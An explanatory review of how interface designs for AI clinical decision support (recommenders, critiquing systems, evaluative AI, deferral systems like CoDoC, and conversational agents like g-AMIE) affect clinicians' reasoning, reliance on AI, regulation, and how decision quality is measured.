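# Clinicians reasoning with AI: interface design and its effect on the quality of clinical decisions

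## What happens when a clinician and an AI work on the same case

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient and leaves the decision to the clinician. Hospitals have used simple forms of it for decades, such as drug interaction warnings and the automated readings printed on heart tracings. Since 2023, many clinicians have also had access to large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that can answer questions and discuss cases in ordinary language. The interface is the part of such a system that the clinician sees and uses. It determines what the AI shows, when and in what form, and whether the clinician can question it. Researchers study the interface separately from the model because the same advice may lead to different decisions depending on how and when the clinician receives it.

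The interest in such tools comes largely from the scale of diagnostic error. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and physicians' reasoning, cites two estimates for the United States. One is that diagnostic errors affect about 12 million adults a year in outpatient care, roughly 5% of patients. The other is that some 795,000 people die or are permanently disabled each year because of such errors. Fifteen conditions account for more than half of these deaths and disabilities. Software that prompted clinicians to consider the right diagnosis in time could prevent some of this harm, provided that its accuracy carries over to the person using it. Sánchez remarks that people seldom examine whether it does.

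### From breathlessness to a decision

In an invented case, a 62-year-old woman comes to an emergency department after two days of worsening breathlessness. She has high blood pressure and smoked for twenty years. A surgeon replaced her knee three weeks ago, but she does not mention the operation until somebody asks.

The physician starts by gathering facts from the patient's story, the examination and some early tests. His questions depend on what he already suspects. An expert interviewed for *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), a study of how physicians judge case analyses, said that patients do not reveal everything at once, so the doctor's reasoning has to guide the questions. A vignette, the written case that experimenters use in place of a patient, often supplies these facts, so the physician does not have to gather them.

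The clinician uses the facts to form a list of possible diagnoses, called the differential. For this woman, it might include heart failure, pneumonia, a flare of chronic lung disease and pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs). An experienced physician recognizes the first few from illness scripts, which are stored patterns that link the kind of person who gets a disease with what goes wrong in the body and how it shows. The physician then checks them with slower, analytical reasoning. Working memory holds only about four items, according to Sánchez, so a physician can easily forget a fifth possibility. He also argues that gaps in knowledge contribute about as much to diagnostic errors as cognitive bias does, disputing the common view that these errors come mostly from thinking too fast. If so, an AI should help most where it supplies knowledge the physician lacks,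 though none of the studies he found tested this directly.

Weighing the evidence means judging how strongly each finding favours one diagnosis over the others. Suppose the physician initially gives embolism a probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. A finding three times as common in patients with an embolism as in patients without one triples those odds to 3 to 4, raising the probability to about 43%. Few clinicians do this calculation at the bedside, but it shows how evidence changes the probability of a diagnosis. The woman's lungs sound clear and her chest X-ray looks normal, which makes pneumonia and heart failure less likely, while her knee operation makes a clot more likely. A blood test for clotting activity would help little, because recent surgery alone can raise the result.

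The physician settles on embolism as the working diagnosis and orders a CT scan of the lung arteries. He still has to decide whether to give a blood thinner before the scan, when the patient's surgical wound is only three weeks old. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) separates diagnostic reasoning ("What is wrong?") from management reasoning ("What should we do?"). A clinician can get the diagnosis right and the management wrong, and an AI can help with either.

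### Where the AI enters

Software can help at any of these steps. It can summarise the woman's records before the physician sees her, flag the knee operation, and read her heart tracing. An LLM given the facts can propose a differential, argue for and against each entry, and suggest the scan. Some newer products also operate the record system themselves. Pennic (2026), in *HLTH26*, describes agents that OpenAI launched in November 2026, which click and type in electronic health records. In one test task, the agent reviewed a child's fracture notes and weight log, then drafted ibuprofen instructions, leaving a clinician to check and approve them.

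The advice can take several forms. An alert appears unprompted and points out a finding without explaining the case, as when monitoring software flags the woman's low oxygen and fast pulse. A recommendation gives an answer, such as "probable pulmonary embolism, order a CT scan". A critique responds to the clinician's own answer. If the physician has written "heart failure, give a diuretic", the system may respond that the clear X-ray fits heart failure poorly and that nobody has ruled out a clot. In a dialogue, the physician can ask which test would distinguish between the leading diagnoses, then mention the knee operation and ask again.

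These forms differ in how much work it takes to check them. Sánchez hypothesizes that an AI flag on a medical image is quick to verify, since the clinician can look at the marked spot, whereas verifying a fluent diagnostic conclusion takes much the same reasoning as reaching it unaided. If he is right, this would explain why a very accurate model might add little to its user's performance. Even quick checks take up time when there are many of them. Sánchez cites an evaluation of a sepsis alert in use at hundreds of American hospitals, in which about 88% of the alerts were false and the software missed two-thirds of the sepsis episodes. Dialogue has a different weakness, because the model often has only the information the clinician types in. If the physician never learns of the knee operation, or leaves it out, the AI works from the same incomplete case as he does.

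### Accepting too much, accepting too little

The oldest concept used to describe these encounters is automation bias, human-factors researchers' term for the tendency to accept automated advice without enough scrutiny. It comes from aviation. *Black Box Warning*, an article on LLMs in infectious disease consultation, recounts that crashes continued after autopilots were introduced, partly because imperfect automated guidance made crews complacent. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, in a discussion of hiring software, quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which people use "automated cues as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The definition covers errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong instruction, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. *Black Box Warning* cites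 a study of heart tracings in which clinicians accepted a machine's incorrect diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases, and unnecessary rhythm drugs and blood thinners followed in 10%. In the breathless woman's case, an error of omission would occur if nobody thought of a clot because the triage software raised no flag.

Overreliance means following AI advice when it is wrong. Experimenters can count how often this happens, unlike automation bias, which is a tendency. The paper *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a study in which clinicians abandoned their own correct decisions for a computerised diagnostic system's wrong advice in 6% of cases. This rate depends on how often the system was wrong, so it does not transfer to a more or less accurate system.

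Underreliance, the opposite failure, means rejecting or ignoring AI advice when it is right. *The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer* calls the underlying tendency algorithm aversion and links it to systems that seem opaque or make users feel they have lost their autonomy. In the example case, the physician has settled on heart failure and dismisses the AI's correct suggestion of embolism because it does not fit what he already believes. A warning that makes clinicians more suspicious of everything the AI produces may reduce overreliance but increase underreliance. Clinicians need a way to tell whether the advice is good in the case at hand.

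Anchoring happens when a first opinion influences later judgement. Suppose the ambulance crew hands the woman over as "known blood pressure, probably heart failure". The physician may then read each later finding in that light, and an AI opinion shown before he has formed his own could anchor him in the same way. The AI can be anchored too. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports simulations based on published hospital cases, with eight models in 21 configurations. Adding a clinician's differential or proposed next steps to the exchange could make the models' subsequent answers better or worse. A physician who types "probable heart failure, what next?" may therefore get his own guess back. If he takes the agreement as confirmation, he updates his odds a second time on evidence he has already used.

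### The puzzle

AI systems often score higher alone than clinicians who have access to them. Clinicians working with AI don't make exactly the same errors as the AI alone, because they reject some of its correct advice, adopt some of its wrong advice, and can cause it to give wrong answers by making wrong suggestions.

In a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4, an LLM from OpenAI, outscored the physicians who could consult it. The trial did not measure why, but its investigators suggested poor prompting, anchoring on the physician's initial differential, and the dismissal of correct suggestions that contradicted a first impression. Sánchez stresses that these explanations are all untested. They also call for different remedies. Training might fix poor prompting, while anchoring depends more on whether the physician or the AI gives a diagnosis first.

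### The models tested and the models in use

Trials of clinicians working with a general-purpose LLM have mostly used OpenAI's GPT-4 (released in March 2023), GPT-4o (May 2024) or GPT-5.1 (November 2025). Two of the main trials tested GPT-4, one with 50 physicians on diagnosis and the other with 92 on management (*Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*).

The models now on sale are much newer than these. The technology site 9to5Mac lists OpenAI's releases from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6, which came out in July 2026. GPT-6 Astra followed in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026). Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November and Google released Gemini 4 Carbon a day later, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). The OpenAI models tested in the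 trials were therefore released at least a year before the newest ones, and GPT-4 more than three and a half years before.

Part of the delay is the ordinary pace of research. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) departs from the pattern by testing a purpose-built model. It also moved quickly, recruiting physicians in the first days of January 2026 and appearing in June. Cost and access also matter. In *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries*, health workers in Lagos used the free ChatGPT-3.5 in March 2024, a year after GPT-4 came out. The older model was presumably closer to what many of them could use at work.

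Much of the research on newer models tests them without a clinician. *Large Language Models as Decision Support in Breast Cancer Management* compared GPT-5.5 with the treatment decisions of a hospital's specialist team for 86 patients, but the team did not use the model to make those decisions. On a benchmark of clinical tasks that OpenAI built, GPT-5.4 inside the company's ChatGPT for Clinicians product scored 59.0 and physicians writing their own answers scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. GPT-5 scored 46.2, GPT-5.2 scored 45.9 and GPT-5.4 without the clinical product scored 48.1. The score rose by about two points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, while the product built around GPT-5.4 added about eleven. OpenAI wrote the test and sells the product, and The Decoder cautions that the benchmark's design may account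 for some of the difference. Still, the figures suggest that comparing the AI in trials with the AI in practice requires looking at the product as well as the model version.

Clinicians are already using the newer systems. Pennic reports that ChatGPT for Clinicians is free for eligible clinicians in the United States and now includes the record-navigating agents, which run on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Luna. In OpenAI's own evaluation, reviewers rated 99% of Astra's actions clinically safe across 325 simulated tasks, but that figure doesn't show how often a busy clinician would catch the remaining 1%.

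The older trials' findings about what GPT-4 got wrong have probably aged badly, but findings about how physicians take advice may last longer. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether the experimenters attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. But a better model also changes the conditions under which clinicians rely on it. When its advice is nearly always right, ignoring it is more likely to be a mistake, and clinicians who receive a rare wrong answer have had little reason to doubt the earlier ones.

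## The main interface designs and how each divides the reasoning

Interfaces differ in which steps of a diagnosis the software performs (proposing possibilities, weighing the evidence, committing to one) and in when its output reaches the clinician. Researchers have mostly built five designs. The woman with the unmentioned knee operation shows where each could help and where it could fail. (A further arrangement, in which software merges independent opinions from the clinician and the AI, belongs with the experiments on who gives an opinion first.)

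### Recommending an answer

In the most common design, the software reads the record or whatever the clinician types and returns a diagnosis or an order, often with an explanation. This answer usually appears before the clinician has decided, and the clinician then accepts or rejects it. If the screen shows "probable pulmonary embolism, order a CT scan", a physician who had forgotten to consider a clot is reminded within seconds. The design therefore works best against errors of omission and gaps in knowledge.

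The weakness of this design is that the software completes all three steps before the physician checks its conclusion. This can lead physicians to rely on the software too much when it is wrong and too little when it is right but unexpected.

The computer scientist Tim Miller (2023) argues in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* that explanations do little to solve this, because they justify the answer the software has already chosen. A physician who asks why the software did not choose heart failure gets the reasons against heart failure but not the reasons for it. Many people also skip the explanation. In one study Miller describes, many expert board-game players did not seriously engage with their AI assistant's recommendations or the reasons for them.

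### Criticising the clinician's plan

A critiquing system waits for the physician's plan, then returns objections and alternatives, or nothing if it finds no fault. The physician then revises the plan or keeps it.

Critiquing systems comment on a plan the clinician has already proposed. ATTENDING, which researchers at Yale built in the early 1980s, took an anaesthetist's plan and a list of the patient's medical problems, and returned a written commentary on the risks of that plan and of the alternatives. Developers at Stanford switched ONCOCIN, a system that advised on chemotherapy, to critiquing because physicians disliked having to override a complete treatment recommendation whenever they wanted a small change. The critiquing version worked out its own plan, compared it with the physician's and commented only where the difference mattered clinically. This kind of system still generates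 a recommendation, but its designers decide how large a disagreement must be before the clinician is told about it.

These early systems used hand-written rules, so each was limited to a narrow field. An LLM can comment on a free-text plan in almost any specialty. A recent example is the traffic-light safety net used in Kenyan clinics.

Since the physician commits first, the AI's opinion cannot anchor his initial judgement. The design works well for catching slips and oversights, such as a missing test or a drug that conflicts with another. It works less well when the physician's whole framing is wrong. Having written down "heart failure", he may defend it, and the model's output may shift towards it too, as the simulations described earlier suggest. If the critic overlooks the clot and returns no comment, the physician may also take its silence as confirmation. Setting the system to comment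 more freely reduces this risk but may produce false warnings on the scale of the sepsis alert.

### Setting out evidence for and against

Miller's own proposal, evaluative AI, makes no recommendation. He explains it by contrasting two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you what to do and then argues for it. Prudence, the model for evaluative AI, asks what you are considering, gives you the evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you raise.

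In the example case, the physician would enter heart failure. The software would list her high blood pressure and breathlessness as evidence for it, and her clear lungs and normal X-ray as evidence against it. He could then do the same for pneumonia and embolism, and would choose among the three himself. A critic typically compares one plan with the answer it would recommend, whereas an evaluative tool treats all hypotheses alike. Miller bases the design on research into expert decision-making, in which experts intuitively reach a few likely options and then look for evidence for and against each.

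Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version that uses a quantity called the weight of evidence. This is the logarithm of the ratio by which a finding multiplies the odds, as in the earlier embolism example:

weight = log [ P(finding, if the hypothesis is true) ÷ P(finding, if it is false) ]

With natural logarithms, a likelihood ratio of three gives a finding a weight of about +1.1, and a ratio of one third gives about −1.1. A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. An interface can show each finding's weight as a bar, and the user can add up the bars. The sum is right only if the findings are independent once the diagnosis is fixed. Otherwise it counts some evidence twice.

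In behavioural experiments, Le and colleagues found that people using this approach decided more accurately and relied on the AI less than people who received a recommendation, and did better than people who received only an explanation. Underreliance was slightly higher than with a recommendation, as one would expect, because people given no answer cannot copy a correct one. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) applies the same method to images of skin lesions, showing the evidence for and against several diagnoses, but it demonstrates the software and does not test it with dermatologists.

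*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) acknowledges that this design takes more mental effort to use and that decision-makers may prefer the ease of a simple recommendation. When Miller polled the audience at a talk, only three of more than a hundred people preferred Bluster, but stating a preference for Prudence takes none of the effort of using it. He also cites experiments in which interfaces that made participants think before seeing an answer somewhat reduced overreliance but were the least liked. Miller limits his proposal to medium- or high-stakes decisions that come up infrequently and leave time to explore, which would exclude much emergency department work.

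Another weakness is that a physician who never thinks of embolism will never ask for the evidence on it. Miller allows the software to help narrow the options to a manageable set, which could include the missing diagnosis. But the software's short list is already partly a recommendation, and the clinician may not look beyond it.

### Answering some cases and deferring the rest

In the designs described so far, a clinician reviews every case. In a deferral system, the AI decides the cases where it is likely to be right and passes the rest to a clinician, who reads them in the usual way. This goes further than showing the clinician how confident the AI is, because some patients' cases never reach a clinician.

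*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022), a preprint later published in *Nature Medicine*, introduces CoDoC. The system is designed for complementarity, meaning that clinician and AI together do better than either alone. It leaves the existing image-reading AI unchanged and adds a small second model, which uses only the first model's confidence score for an image to decide whether to accept the AI's answer or defer to a clinician.

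The second model is trained on past cases, each with the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis, established by a biopsy or a laboratory test. It estimates how often the AI and the clinician are each right at every score, and it defers to the clinician at the scores where the clinician does better. Which of them does better depends on how the designers weigh sensitivity (the share of diseased patients the system catches) against specificity (the share of healthy people it correctly clears).

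Suppose the past cases include 100 women with breast cancer and 10,000 without. In one band of scores, the AI would recall all 10 women with cancer and all 200 without for further tests. Radiologists caught 8 of those 10 cancers and cleared 180 of the 200 healthy women. Deferring this band to the radiologists would therefore lower sensitivity by 2 points and raise specificity by 1.8 points. If the two count equally, the AI should keep the band. If the screening programme gives specificity 60% of the weight, the weighted gain is 1.08 and the weighted loss is 0.8, so the band should go to the radiologists. These estimates vary erratically between bands when there are few cancers to learn from, so Dvijotham and colleagues smoothed them. Smoothing improved results on new patients when the set of past cases was small, but made almost no difference when it was large.

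The main test of CoDoC used stored mammograms from 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom had biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. Standard practice there is for two people to read each mammogram, with a third opinion if necessary. This caught 67.6% of the cancers and cleared 96.1% of the women without one. The AI alone caught 64.9% and cleared 93.9%. CoDoC, deferring to the same double reading, caught 68.3% and cleared 96.9% when set to favour specificity, and cut the human readings per case from 2.1 to 0.7. When set to favour sensitivity, it caught 71.0% and cleared 95.1%. The paper's abstract reports 25% fewer false positives than double reading, although the specificities in the results table imply a reduction of about 20%.

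A second test used a different AI and 7,074 American breast examinations. CoDoC matched the single radiologist's sensitivity of 96.7% and raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9%, with about half as many human readings. But the test set contained only about 30 cancers, so one more missed cancer would have lowered the sensitivity by about three points.

The tuberculosis results show more about when deferral can work. The researchers took chest X-rays from 23,954 people at screening centres in Dhaka, used half to train the deferral model and half to test it, and tried it with five commercial AI systems. For three of them, deferring some X-rays to radiologists raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 points without a meaningful loss of sensitivity. For the two most accurate systems, it brought no gain. To check whether a better deferral rule might have helped, the researchers trained the model on the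 test cases, which should give the best result any such rule could reach. It still barely beat the AI alone, because the radiologists were not reliable enough at any confidence level to improve on those two systems. As image-reading AI gets better, deferral may more often bring no gain.

All these figures come from simulation. The researchers combined stored AI scores with opinions that radiologists had already given, in most cases years earlier and without knowing that an AI might refer cases to them. A radiologist using CoDoC would know that she was seeing mainly images with uncertain AI scores, which could make her more careful or more likely to recall patients. Because CoDoC refers only the uncertain cases, no radiologist checks the AI's confident mistakes. It can also miss incidental findings. As Dvijotham and colleagues point out, a person reading a chest X-ray for tuberculosis may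 see another disease that the software does not look for.

### Taking the history and drafting the plan

The last design gives the AI the most work. The AI interviews the patient, forms a differential diagnosis and drafts a plan, and a physician reviews the result. Google has developed this design furthest with AMIE, an LLM-based system for medical conversations.

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tests g-AMIE, a version of AMIE that may not give patients individual medical advice. It asks about symptoms and history by text, forms a provisional differential, and asks more questions to distinguish between the possible diagnoses. A second AI agent checks every message before the patient receives it and rewrites any that contain a diagnosis or a recommendation. After the conversation, g-AMIE writes a clinical note in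 the standard order (the patient's account, measurable findings, assessment, plan) and drafts a message telling the patient what is probably wrong and what to do next.

The physician later reviews all of this on a screen that Google designed with ten outpatient doctors. The transcript is on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. She can edit the note and the message before she approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. The patient gets no advice until the physician has decided.

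In the trial, actors played patients in 60 invented scenarios. Each actor went through the same scenario three times, once with g-AMIE, once with a physician early in their career, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the human interviewers had to withhold advice and write a note and a message. Experienced physicians then reviewed the files without knowing who had produced them, and other physicians rated the results. An automated rater scored the first two measures in the table.

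| Measure | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis listed first | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Reference next steps included in the plan | 38.5% | 32.9% | 34.1% |
| Reviewer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Raters judged the overall result favourably after review | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |
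| Reviewer's edits failed to improve the diagnosis | 93.3% | 80.0% | 83.3% |

The last row matters most for a design that depends on review. The reviewing physicians' edits improved g-AMIE's differential in about 4 of the 60 scenarios and made it worse in 13. Independent raters thought the reviewer had edited the patient message inappropriately in 43.3% of cases. But the reviewers consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had made up or recalled incorrectly, and their edits improved its follow-up recommendations. In one of its errors, g-AMIE missed a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated gallbladder inflammation as less likely.

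Vedadi and colleagues offer several explanations. A differential that starts out good has more room to get worse than to get better. The reviewers had no training in the task, and they may have been editing for billing or for the next doctor, while the raters looked only at clinical quality. These explanations are reasonable, and better training might change the result, but the trial does not show that a physician's approval, the design's main safeguard, made the AI's diagnoses safer.

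The comparison with clinicians also needs care, because the human interviewers had to hold back advice they would normally give and worked in a text chat they had not practised using. No experienced physician handled the scenarios from start to finish, so the trial cannot show whether g-AMIE with a reviewer does better than the reviewer would alone. Reviewing took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation, but that figure comes from a comparison with an earlier study. Some reviewers found the work tiring, partly because g-AMIE wrote long notes.

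Review is also limited because even a careful physician sees only what the interview brought out. On average, g-AMIE covered 64.2% of the warning signs that the scenario writers had listed, more than either group of clinicians, and no clinician would be expected to ask about all of them. But if the AI never asks the breathless woman about recent surgery, the reviewer gets a fluent, well-organised note that doesn't mention the knee operation. The reviewer can ask for a follow-up only if something makes her suspect the gap.

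*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) later tested AMIE with 100 real patients, all adults, who chatted with it up to five days before an urgent care appointment at a Boston clinic. Because this version did discuss possible diagnoses with patients, though tentatively, a physician watched every conversation live, ready to interrupt. No conversation met the criteria for stopping it, but supervisors interjected three times, once to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. The patient's own clinician received the transcript, a summary and the list of possible diagnoses before the visit.

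Eight weeks later, researchers looked up the final diagnosis for the 98 patients who had attended. It was on AMIE's list in 90% of cases and at the top in 56%. Raters who did not know the source found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinicians in the quality of the differential, or in how appropriate and safe their plans were. They rated the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective.

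The study had no group of patients without AMIE, so it cannot show whether the interview improved anyone's care. The clinicians' diagnoses were also not independent of AMIE's, because the clinicians, who had examined the patient, could read AMIE's list before forming their own. In 52 of the 98 cases no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so it rested on clinical judgement, which AMIE's list may have influenced. Of the 60 clinicians who returned a survey, 16 had not had a chance to read AMIE's material before the appointment. A randomised comparison should be more informative. *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (Schaekermann and Chen, 2026) announced one with the American provider Included Health, and Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes it as under way.

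### What the rules ask of the interface

In the United States, whether decision support software is regulated as a medical device depends partly on its interface. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some of this software from the definition of a medical device, and *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026), final guidance from the Food and Drug Administration, explains how the agency interprets the exemption. Software must meet four criteria to be exempt. Among other things, it must not analyse medical images or signals, which rules out tools such as CoDoC. It must also work with medical information and support a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.

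The fourth criterion concerns the interface directly. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) quotes the requirement that the software let the professional "independently review the basis for the recommendations", so that she does not rely primarily on them. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use, patient population and required inputs, and explain in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm. An article in the National Law Review adds that the clinician should see relevant patient information, including what is unknown.

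A description of how an LLM was built and tested does little to explain why it suggested embolism for this woman. A list of missing information could be more useful. A line reading "no information on recent surgery" would prompt the physician to ask the question that decides the diagnosis, and it would help in any design that involves a clinician.

The 2026 version also loosens an earlier restriction. Hooper Lundy, another law firm, reports that the FDA will not enforce device requirements against software that gives a single clinically appropriate recommendation. That makes the plain recommender easier to sell without review, although it leaves the clinician less to do than any other design. A second National Law Review analysis finds that the FDA has removed most of the language that automatically excluded software for time-critical decisions, but now considers time pressure and the degree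 of automation when judging whether a clinician can really review the basis for a recommendation. The same interface might therefore avoid device requirements in a routine clinic but not in a resuscitation room.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. The design must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias. Medical software generally counts as high-risk if an outside body must assess it under the EU's device rules. These duties do not apply yet because an amending law, in force since July 2026, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

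The FDA's fourth criterion and Article 14 of the EU AI Act both deal with what a clinician is able to do. The FDA's criterion is met if she can review the basis of a recommendation, whether or not she does, and Article 14 sets no limit on how often users may follow wrong advice. Reviewers in the g-AMIE trial had the full transcript, editing tools and the power to refuse, but their edits still worsened the differential diagnosis more often than they improved it.

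## How a change in decision quality is measured

The physicians who reviewed g-AMIE's work made its diagnoses worse more often than better, yet independent raters judged about two-thirds of the reviewed cases favourably overall. These findings differ because they measure different things in the same 60 scenarios. Any claim that an interface improves decisions also depends on how the researchers scored the decisions and what they compared them with.

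### Right and wrong diagnoses

The simplest method is to compare the clinician's diagnosis with a reference answer and report the percentage of cases in which the two match. In a vignette study, the reference answer usually comes from later tests on the real patient the case is based on, or from a panel of experts. In live care, the correct diagnosis is often uncertain, as the Boston study of AMIE showed.

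The percentage also depends on which answers count as correct. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, an experiment with physicians in radiology, one group saw an LLM's list of possible diagnoses. The accuracy reported for that group counts a case as correct if the true diagnosis appears anywhere in the top five. Counting only first choices lowers it to 65%. A group allowed five attempts has an advantage over a group allowed one, regardless of the quality of the advice.

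Counting right answers gives all wrong answers the same score. A physician who wrongly diagnoses a breathless woman with pneumonia and admits her to hospital scores zero, and so does one who wrongly blames anxiety and sends her home. Counting also gives a lucky guess the same score as a correct answer reached by careful reasoning.

### Rubrics and the people who apply them

A rubric gives credit for the reasoning as well as the answer. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) uses a rubric adapted from an exercise called structured reflection. The physician reads a case, lists three possible diagnoses, writes down the findings for and against each, names the most likely one and proposes up to three next steps.

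Each plausible diagnosis earns one point. For each diagnosis, the supporting findings earn up to two points and the opposing findings up to two more. The final diagnosis earns two points if it is the best answer, and one if it is only plausible or not specific enough. The next steps earn up to two points. The maximum seems to be 19 points, including two for the final diagnosis.

Suppose the physician in the example lists heart failure, pneumonia and embolism, gives the right findings for and against all three, and proposes the right tests, but wrongly names pneumonia as the most likely diagnosis. He loses one point and scores 95%. An LLM could therefore raise physicians' scores by helping them write fuller answers, without leading any more of them to the right diagnosis. If it improved only their final choice, their scores would barely change.

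Graders have to decide what counts as partly correct, so their judgement affects the result. In the trial, two physicians graded each case independently, without knowing whether its writer had used the LLM. If their scores differed by more than 10%, they met and tried to agree. The usual measure of agreement between graders is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

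If two graders agree on 80% of answers and chance alone would produce 50%, kappa is 0.6. Weighted kappa counts small disagreements less than large ones. Goh and colleagues' graders reached a weighted kappa of 0.66, which the researchers describe as substantial agreement. That still leaves a fair amount of noise in the scores, which makes a small difference between groups harder to detect. Blinding also has limits, because a grader who has read many chatbot answers may recognise the style.

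A second statistic, Cronbach's alpha, measures how closely the scores on a rubric's parts vary together, with a maximum of 1. It was 0.64 for the whole rubric and 0.67 without the final diagnosis. The final diagnosis therefore correlated fairly weakly with the rest of the score, which is a good reason to report it separately.

In the trial, physicians scored 2 percentage points higher on the rubric with the LLM (95% confidence interval from 4 points lower to 8 points higher). Their odds of naming an at least partly correct final diagnosis were 1.9 times as high (interval from 0.9 to 4.0). Both intervals include no effect. But the researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of 8 points, so it could easily have missed a gain of 3 or 4 points.

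Work that scores well for general quality can also contain serious mistakes. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pooled studies of clinicians working with LLMs and found that documentation improved while factual error rates remained at roughly 26% to 36%. They want future trials to measure the same core outcomes, giving priority to safety and errors.

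### Sensitivity and specificity

For decisions with only two options, such as whether to recall a woman after a mammogram, overall accuracy is misleading when the disease is rare. Declaring every woman in CoDoC's English test healthy would have been right 98.4% of the time, compared with about 95.6% for standard double reading, but it would have missed every cancer. Researchers avoid the problem by reporting sensitivity and specificity separately.

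An interface can raise either sensitivity or specificity by lowering the other. If an AI's marks on an image make radiologists more willing to recall patients, they will find more cancers but also recall more healthy women, without getting any better at telling the two groups apart. To address this, some image-reading studies ask readers to rate how suspicious each image looks. They use the ratings to calculate the area under the curve, the chance that a randomly chosen image with disease gets a higher rating than one without. This measures how well readers separate the two groups across all possible thresholds, but a clinician works at only one. None of these figures shows whether the extra cancers would ever have harmed the women who had them.

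### What clinicians do and what happens to patients

Process measures record how clinicians work, including the time they take, the questions they ask and the tests they order. They are quick to collect, but their meaning is often unclear. Goh and colleagues estimated that physicians with the LLM spent 82 seconds less on each case, with an interval from 195 seconds less to 31 seconds more. Even if the saving were certain, it could reflect more efficient work or less thought. g-AMIE asked about more warning signs than the clinicians did, but extra questions help a patient only if an answer changes the plan.

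Patient outcomes matter most and are the hardest to measure, because most patients will do well or badly whatever the software suggests. Suppose 5% of patients suffer a serious complication and better decisions would reduce this to 4%. A trial would need about 6,700 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if the same clinicians treated many of them.

Even a large trial of decision support may be hard to interpret. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, point out that decision support affects patients only through what the clinician decides. If outcomes do not change, the advice may have been poor, or it may have been good but presented in a form clinicians could not use. Researchers can distinguish these explanations only if they also record the AI's recommendations and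 the clinicians' decisions.

### Uplift and complementarity

Whatever the score, researchers need something to compare it with. Writing Q for the average quality of decisions on any of these measures, the two main comparisons are:

uplift = Q(clinician with AI) − Q(clinician alone)

complementarity: Q(clinician with AI) > the higher of Q(clinician alone) and Q(AI alone)

A study can find uplift without complementarity. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, reanalysed seven studies in which clinicians gave an answer, saw an AI's advice and answered again. In one, 21 medical professionals read heart tracings. They were right 59% of the time alone and 66% after the advice, an uplift of 7 points, but the AI alone was right 70% of the time. In another, 21 endoscopists diagnosed bowel lesions from video clips. They were right 77% of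 the time alone and 80% after the advice, and the AI alone was right 73% of the time, so this study found both uplift and complementarity.

Uplift is the more useful figure where a clinician must make the decision for legal or safety reasons, and the only choice is whether to provide an AI. Complementarity matters where the AI could decide alone, because it shows whether the clinician's involvement makes the decisions more accurate. If a team does worse than the AI on vignettes, that does not prove the AI should see patients by itself, because a person has already gathered the facts in the vignettes and written them down.

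### Switching rates and their denominators

The gap between uplift and complementarity comes from what clinicians do when they disagree with the AI. Suppose clinicians answer 200 cases, each one before and after seeing the AI's advice. They adopt the AI's answer in 60% of the cases where only the AI is right (helpful switches) and in 30% of the cases where only they are right (harmful switches). They never change an answer when they and the AI are both right or both wrong. The table shows the results with an accurate AI and with a poor one.

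| | AI right in 160 cases | AI right in 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Both right at first | 120 | 70 |
| Only the clinician right | 20 | 70 |
| Only the AI right | 40 | 30 |
| Neither right | 20 | 30 |
| Helpful switches | 24 | 18 |
| Harmful switches | 6 | 21 |
| Clinician right at first | 140 (70%) | 140 (70%) |
| Clinician right after advice | 158 (79%) | 137 (68.5%) |
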